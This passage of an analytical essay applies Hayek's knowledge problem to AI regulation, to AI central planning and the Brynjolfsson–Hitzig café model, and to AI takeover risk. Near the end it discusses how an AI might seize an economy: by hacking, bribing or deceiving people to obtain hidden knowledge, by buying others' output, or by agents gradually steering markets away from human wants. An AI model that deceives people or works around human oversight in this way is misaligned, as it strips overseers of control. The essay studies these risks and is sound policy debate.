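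Kiesling and Lee want agencies to act without waiting for certainty, which on Hayek's account will never arrive, but to make their rules easy to revise. A sunset clause, for example, makes a rule expire unless somebody renews it, and a pilot programme tries a rule on a small scale first. They also value differences between states' rules, because other states can compare the results. Texas generally bars electricity utilities from owning public car chargers, California divides the work between utilities and private companies, and Florida let utilities build charging networks before changing course in 2024.

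Some critics of AI regulation want the same safeguards. In comments to regulators, the International Center for Law & Economics asks for sunset clauses and periodic review in future AI rules. But revision works best when people can see how a rule has performed, as they can with car chargers. If a rule exists to prevent a rare catastrophe and none happens for ten years, a reviewer will struggle to tell whether the rule worked or was never needed. Records of near misses would help, which is another reason to collect incident reports.

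Deregulation can also make mistakes hard to reverse. The Daily Economy's article praises the states as laboratories of democracy but calls on Congress to stop them from restricting the training or use of AI. A similar proposal in Congress in 2025 would have barred most state AI regulation for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the ban if it had turned out to be a mistake. The knowledge problem is therefore as much a reason to be wary of a long ban on regulation as of regulation that is fixed for just as long.

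### Do modest powers stay modest?

Dean Ball, the policy writer who called neural networks spontaneous orders, takes a position between the critics and the regulators. According to *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026), Ball sees a strong case against broad ex ante regulation but also thinks that highly capable systems pose risks that are hard to dismiss, especially in hacking and biology. He wants AI governance to depend on private bodies at least as much as on government. In one version, the government sets safety goals and licenses independent organisations to verify that AI systems meet them. Participation is voluntary, and companies that take part gain a better reputation and sometimes protection from lawsuits.

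Ball's plan has some Hayekian appeal, since several verifiers could try different methods and the government would not have to know the best one. But the government would still have to recognise a competent verifier, and Hayek saw the same difficulty in choosing experts. Winter and Bullock point out that the plan depends on a capable government office to supervise the verifiers.

Kristian Stout objects that such a system reorganises state control instead of replacing it. The verifiers need licences, access to companies' private systems, and the authority to demand information and withdraw certificates. The companies they judge also pay them, as banks paid the credit-rating agencies. Stout prefers clear rules against particular kinds of misuse, and perhaps identity checks on people who want access to the most dangerous capabilities. This approach needs less administration, but someone still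 has to find out which capabilities are dangerous. It also does little about AI systems that cause harm that no human intended.

More broadly, the critics reply that modest powers grow. Depp expects politics to turn limited oversight steadily into extensive control. Wayne Crews makes a similar point in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Crews praises President Trump's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI for rejecting licences but sees hints of a growing government role in identifying "frontier" models and choosing "trusted partners". Officials also have a motive to expand their powers, because the public blames them for disasters and rarely notices the inventions they prevented.

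Winter and Bullock reply that legislatures can supervise the agencies and that reporting and testing powers are hard to abuse. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers, citing the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a company over a contract negotiation. That example rather supports the critics, as does Winter and Bullock's readiness to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on preparation. They say that even a 5 per cent chance of success would justify the cost of a measure a thousand times over, but this calculation has no firmer basis than most estimates of p(doom).

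State requirements for AI have grown from published frameworks in California to compulsory audits in Illinois, and members of Congress now propose requiring approval before release. Over the same period, the federal government abandoned its reporting rule and chose voluntary arrangements. Powers over AI can evidently shrink as well as grow, at least when a new president dislikes them. Sunset clauses would make cutting them back depend less on who wins an election, because officials who wanted to keep a power would have to persuade legislators to renew it.

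## Would dispersed knowledge limit an advanced AI as well?

If no planner can gather a society's knowledge, perhaps no AI can either, and an AI that tried to take control of the world would fail for much the same reasons as a planning ministry. Dean Ball makes a similar argument. In 2026 a reader of his essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*, whom Ball addresses as Congressman Beyer, asked him why he was sceptical of existential risk when several leading AI researchers fear it. Ball answered on Hyperdimensional that knowledge is scattered very unevenly across the world and that AI will not change this.

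Ball says that missing data holds back his own use of AI agents more than any weakness in the models. He expects the world to "remain illegible", partly because companies will want to keep it that way. For example, a semiconductor factory owner who uses AI agents will insist that the developer never share the factory's data with competitors. Developers and their customers will therefore supervise what the agents can see, which lets people limit what an agent knows.

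Ball doesn't name Hayek in this reply, but the argument is recognisably the knowledge problem. Its weak point is that people have to keep the knowledge dispersed, and they could fail to. The factory owner needs a guarantee because the developer could otherwise see a great deal. If competing factories all rent agents from the same few developers, only contracts and good security keep their secrets separate.

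### Could a better computer run an economy?

Whether the knowledge problem would also limit an AI depends on why central planning failed. Some people think the planners mainly lacked computing power. Oskar Lange, one of the socialist economists Hayek was answering in 1945, later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age", according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* (2026). In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network, but the Soviet authorities balked at the price. *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy, also attributes the failures of planning mainly to the difficulty of collecting and processing so much data. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, quote the legal scholar Feng Xiang, who thinks AI offers the first real alternative to market signals.

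If these writers are right, better machines could solve the problem. But Hayek thought the hard part was getting the facts, not calculating with them. His modern defenders give two reasons why an AI could not get those facts.

One reason dispersed knowledge might limit an advanced AI is that much of it is tacit, meaning people can use it without being able to put it into words. The Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower's story but could not list the cues she is responding to. A recording of the meeting would capture some of them, but somebody has to decide what to record, and that decision already takes judgement.

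Tacit knowledge has proved easier for AI to acquire than this suggests. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who developed the idea, held that learning the theory of the motorcar could not replace a driver's skill. Cars now drive themselves, and they learned largely from recorded driving, so nobody had to put the skill into words. The Cosmos Institute replies that driving mostly requires seeing and moving, whereas the bank manager has to interpret people. One of its readers answered that predictions about which skills AI will fail to learn have a poor record over the past decade.

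The other reason, which Depp also gives against regulators, is that some knowledge does not exist until people act. In 1979 Akio Morita of Sony launched the Walkman although the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. No database contained the demand, because people came to want the product only after they had seen it. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, makes this the main objection to AI planning. On this view, AI is very good at collating information that somebody already has, but people discover new knowledge by acting purposefully in a market. Davidson calls AI "an ex-ante, non-market mechanism" and concludes that it does not make central planning more viable for either a country or a company.

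This is a good argument against a planner who hopes to calculate everything from existing data. But an AI could take part in the market, launching a product to see whether anyone buys it, as Morita did. However clever it was, it would still have to run the experiment, wait for customers and lose money on its mistakes. That would slow it down without making the task impossible. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, notes that neither Hayek nor his teacher Ludwig von Mises gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle.

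AI's recent solutions to famous open problems in mathematics give little support to either side, because a mathematician can prove a theorem without knowing what is happening elsewhere. The proofs show that AI systems can reason extremely well, but not whether they could find out the kind of local fact Hayek had in mind, such as which tramp steamer is about to sail half empty.

### How much would an AI need to predict?

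Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School extends Hayek's argument from planning to forecasting. In *The AI Calculation Debate*, Sunstein (2024) argues that no AI could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, or in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data, not to randomness. Such outcomes depend on a very large number of factors and on how people influence one another.

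The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) describes one of his examples. In a research contest, 160 teams used machine learning to predict what would happen to families with unmarried parents over the following year. Although the teams had years of unusually rich data, their models did only slightly better than chance. The contest predates today's AI systems, but a better model still could not find information that the data did not contain.

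Sunstein concedes that AI can sometimes forecast better than people, and that with enough data it might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system. This matters for control because an AI that pursued power would need to choose actions that succeed more often than its opponents' do, and it could do that without knowing which singer will be famous. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball, argues more generally that people already reshape the world without perfectly predicting complex systems, so we should start to worry when an AI gets better at reshaping it than we are.

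### Cafés and command economies

In March 2026 the conservative news site Hot Air published *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning*, which quotes Thomas Edsall's claim in a column that AI "blasts a gaping hole in Hayek's thesis". Edsall relies on a paper by two economists, but their formal argument is narrower than his claim.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask who should own the assets of a business such as a chain of cafés. Headquarters can coordinate the cafés if it owns the assets, but local managers have more reason to learn what their neighbourhoods like if they are the owners. A manager who owns the ovens can still earn a living if negotiations with headquarters break down. The paper proves formally what Hayek concluded, that local ownership produces more as long as managers cannot pass on their local knowledge.

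AI changes the result in two ways. It turns some local knowledge into data that headquarters can own, and it lets headquarters process data from more cafés at once. Suppose there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can process *K* of them. Let *λ* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and *α* the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could earn without headquarters. Central ownership produces more whenever

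*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

If there are ten cafés, *α* is 0.2 and headquarters can process only two of the cafés, coordination has to multiply the return more than sixfold before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If headquarters can process all ten, a gain of about 24 per cent is enough.

The economists find early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent today. Much of this happened before modern AI, so it is better evidence about computers in general than about AI.

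None of it amounts to central planning of a whole economy. A cookie company still buys its flour at market prices, and Davidson argues that planning inside a company works only because outside markets supply such prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, but they expect some decisions to stay local, such as those in cases too rare for an AI to have learned from similar ones. One of the Cosmos Institute's readers suggests that AI could make society much more centralized even without a central planner. Neither an ant colony nor a human body has one, but the body is far more centralized.

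AI could also favor decentralization. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published response to the paper, Goldfarb points out that a chain's headquarters has tacit knowledge too, for instance about marketing and supply chains. If AI made that knowledge available to the owner of a single restaurant, the owner might no longer need a chain. Goldfarb also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms.

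### Seizing an economy takes less knowledge than running one

An AI might be able to seize an economy even if Hayek's defenders are right that no AI could ever plan one well. Many governments rule territories that they manage badly. In *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, Drago and Laine (2025) rely on Hayek to argue against centralized AI, but they admit in a footnote that one can take over the world without being able to run it well.

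In a June 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, Acemoglu criticizes "AI socialism", the hope that AI will let a benevolent planner allocate everything. He doubts that a language model could handle dispersed knowledge, but he would worry about the concentration of power even if it could. His example is the famine of the early 1930s, in which five million Ukrainians died. Stalin had enough information to take as much grain as possible and used it to do so, so the famine was not caused by miscalculation.

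Destruction may take even less knowledge. A virus can spread without its maker knowing anything about the people who catch it. Ball told Beyer that an AI might plausibly design a bioweapon able to wipe out humanity, and he supports strong biosecurity partly for that reason. His argument from dispersed knowledge therefore applies to AI takeover but doesn't rule out extinction by bioweapon.

Ball makes a fuller argument against takeover in another essay, which *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* quotes. He argues that an AI would need capital, would have to deal with systems that even a superintelligence could not easily predict, would repeatedly face procedures with human oversight, and would have to discover knowledge that people deliberately hide, such as the expertise of staff at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker. Ball thinks this combination makes success highly unlikely.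 The reply is that secrets leak. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and an AI could hack, bribe or deceive people as human spies do. This answers the point about secrecy better than the point about combined obstacles, since a plan with many uncertain steps can fail at any of them.

But an AI might not need the secrets. People who buy a chip don't know how TSMC made it, just as Hayek's manufacturers didn't know why tin had become scarce. An AI with money to spend could likewise use other people's knowledge by buying what they make. Because knowledge is dispersed, it would still depend on people willing to trade with it. They would have some power to stop it, provided they realised what they were trading with.

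### Many agents instead of one

Ball's argument is about a single AI that knows everything, which may never exist. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen predicted that AI agents will form their own markets, perhaps with their own currencies, and that this will show that Hayek was right about how decentralized systems develop. Patel suggested that billions of AI copies exchanging tacit knowledge could be much more powerful than people expect. Cowen agreed that they would be highly productive but expected human behaviour, law and regulation to slow them down. He added that nobody yet understands what tacit knowledge means for an AI.

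People could lose control of the economy even if each of these agents knew only its own small part of it, as Ball expects. Markets respond to whoever has money to spend. If AI agents did most of the earning and spending, prices would increasingly reflect the agents' goals, and human wants would count for less. Companies and individuals could bring this about without anyone planning it, by handing over one task after another to agents that did the work more cheaply. Hayek's argument doesn't rule this out, since he was explaining how an order can work without anyone in charge of it.

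### Planners in private companies

Critics of regulation usually use Hayek's argument against governments. In his 1945 essay, however, he described monopoly as a "halfway house" between central planning and competition, and some writers now use his argument against AI companies.

Acemoglu considers centralization the deeper challenge that AI raises for Hayek. In 2023 he wrote that the technology, led by Google and Microsoft, may inherently require a good deal of it, and that he could easily imagine much of humanity getting its information from the same model. He still wants the decentralization Hayek wanted, but he no longer trusts markets to produce it on their own, so he thinks it may require regulation.

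Drago and Laine object to any single AI with total control, whoever runs it. They argue that its owners would have to watch and listen to everybody to collect the knowledge it would need to plan well, and that people have always resisted such surveillance. If the owners succeeded, a dictator could take over the whole apparatus at once. Drago and Laine call this risk "P(Stalin)". Cowen similarly worries that somebody might corrupt any one mind that understood or controlled everything. Hot Air expresses less concern about Silicon Valley, on the grounds that its leaders do not resemble Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping. But the people who build such a system may not end up controlling it.

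Drago and Laine want AI models that learn from one person's knowledge and work for that person, so that people keep their economic importance and with it some political power. They were planning to build such models themselves, which gives them a stake in the argument. But wide access to powerful AI, as Goldfarb points out, could also make cyberattacks and advanced weapons accessible to many more people. If the main danger is the engineered disease that Ball concedes is possible, a powerful AI in every household could be riskier than a few in monitored companies.
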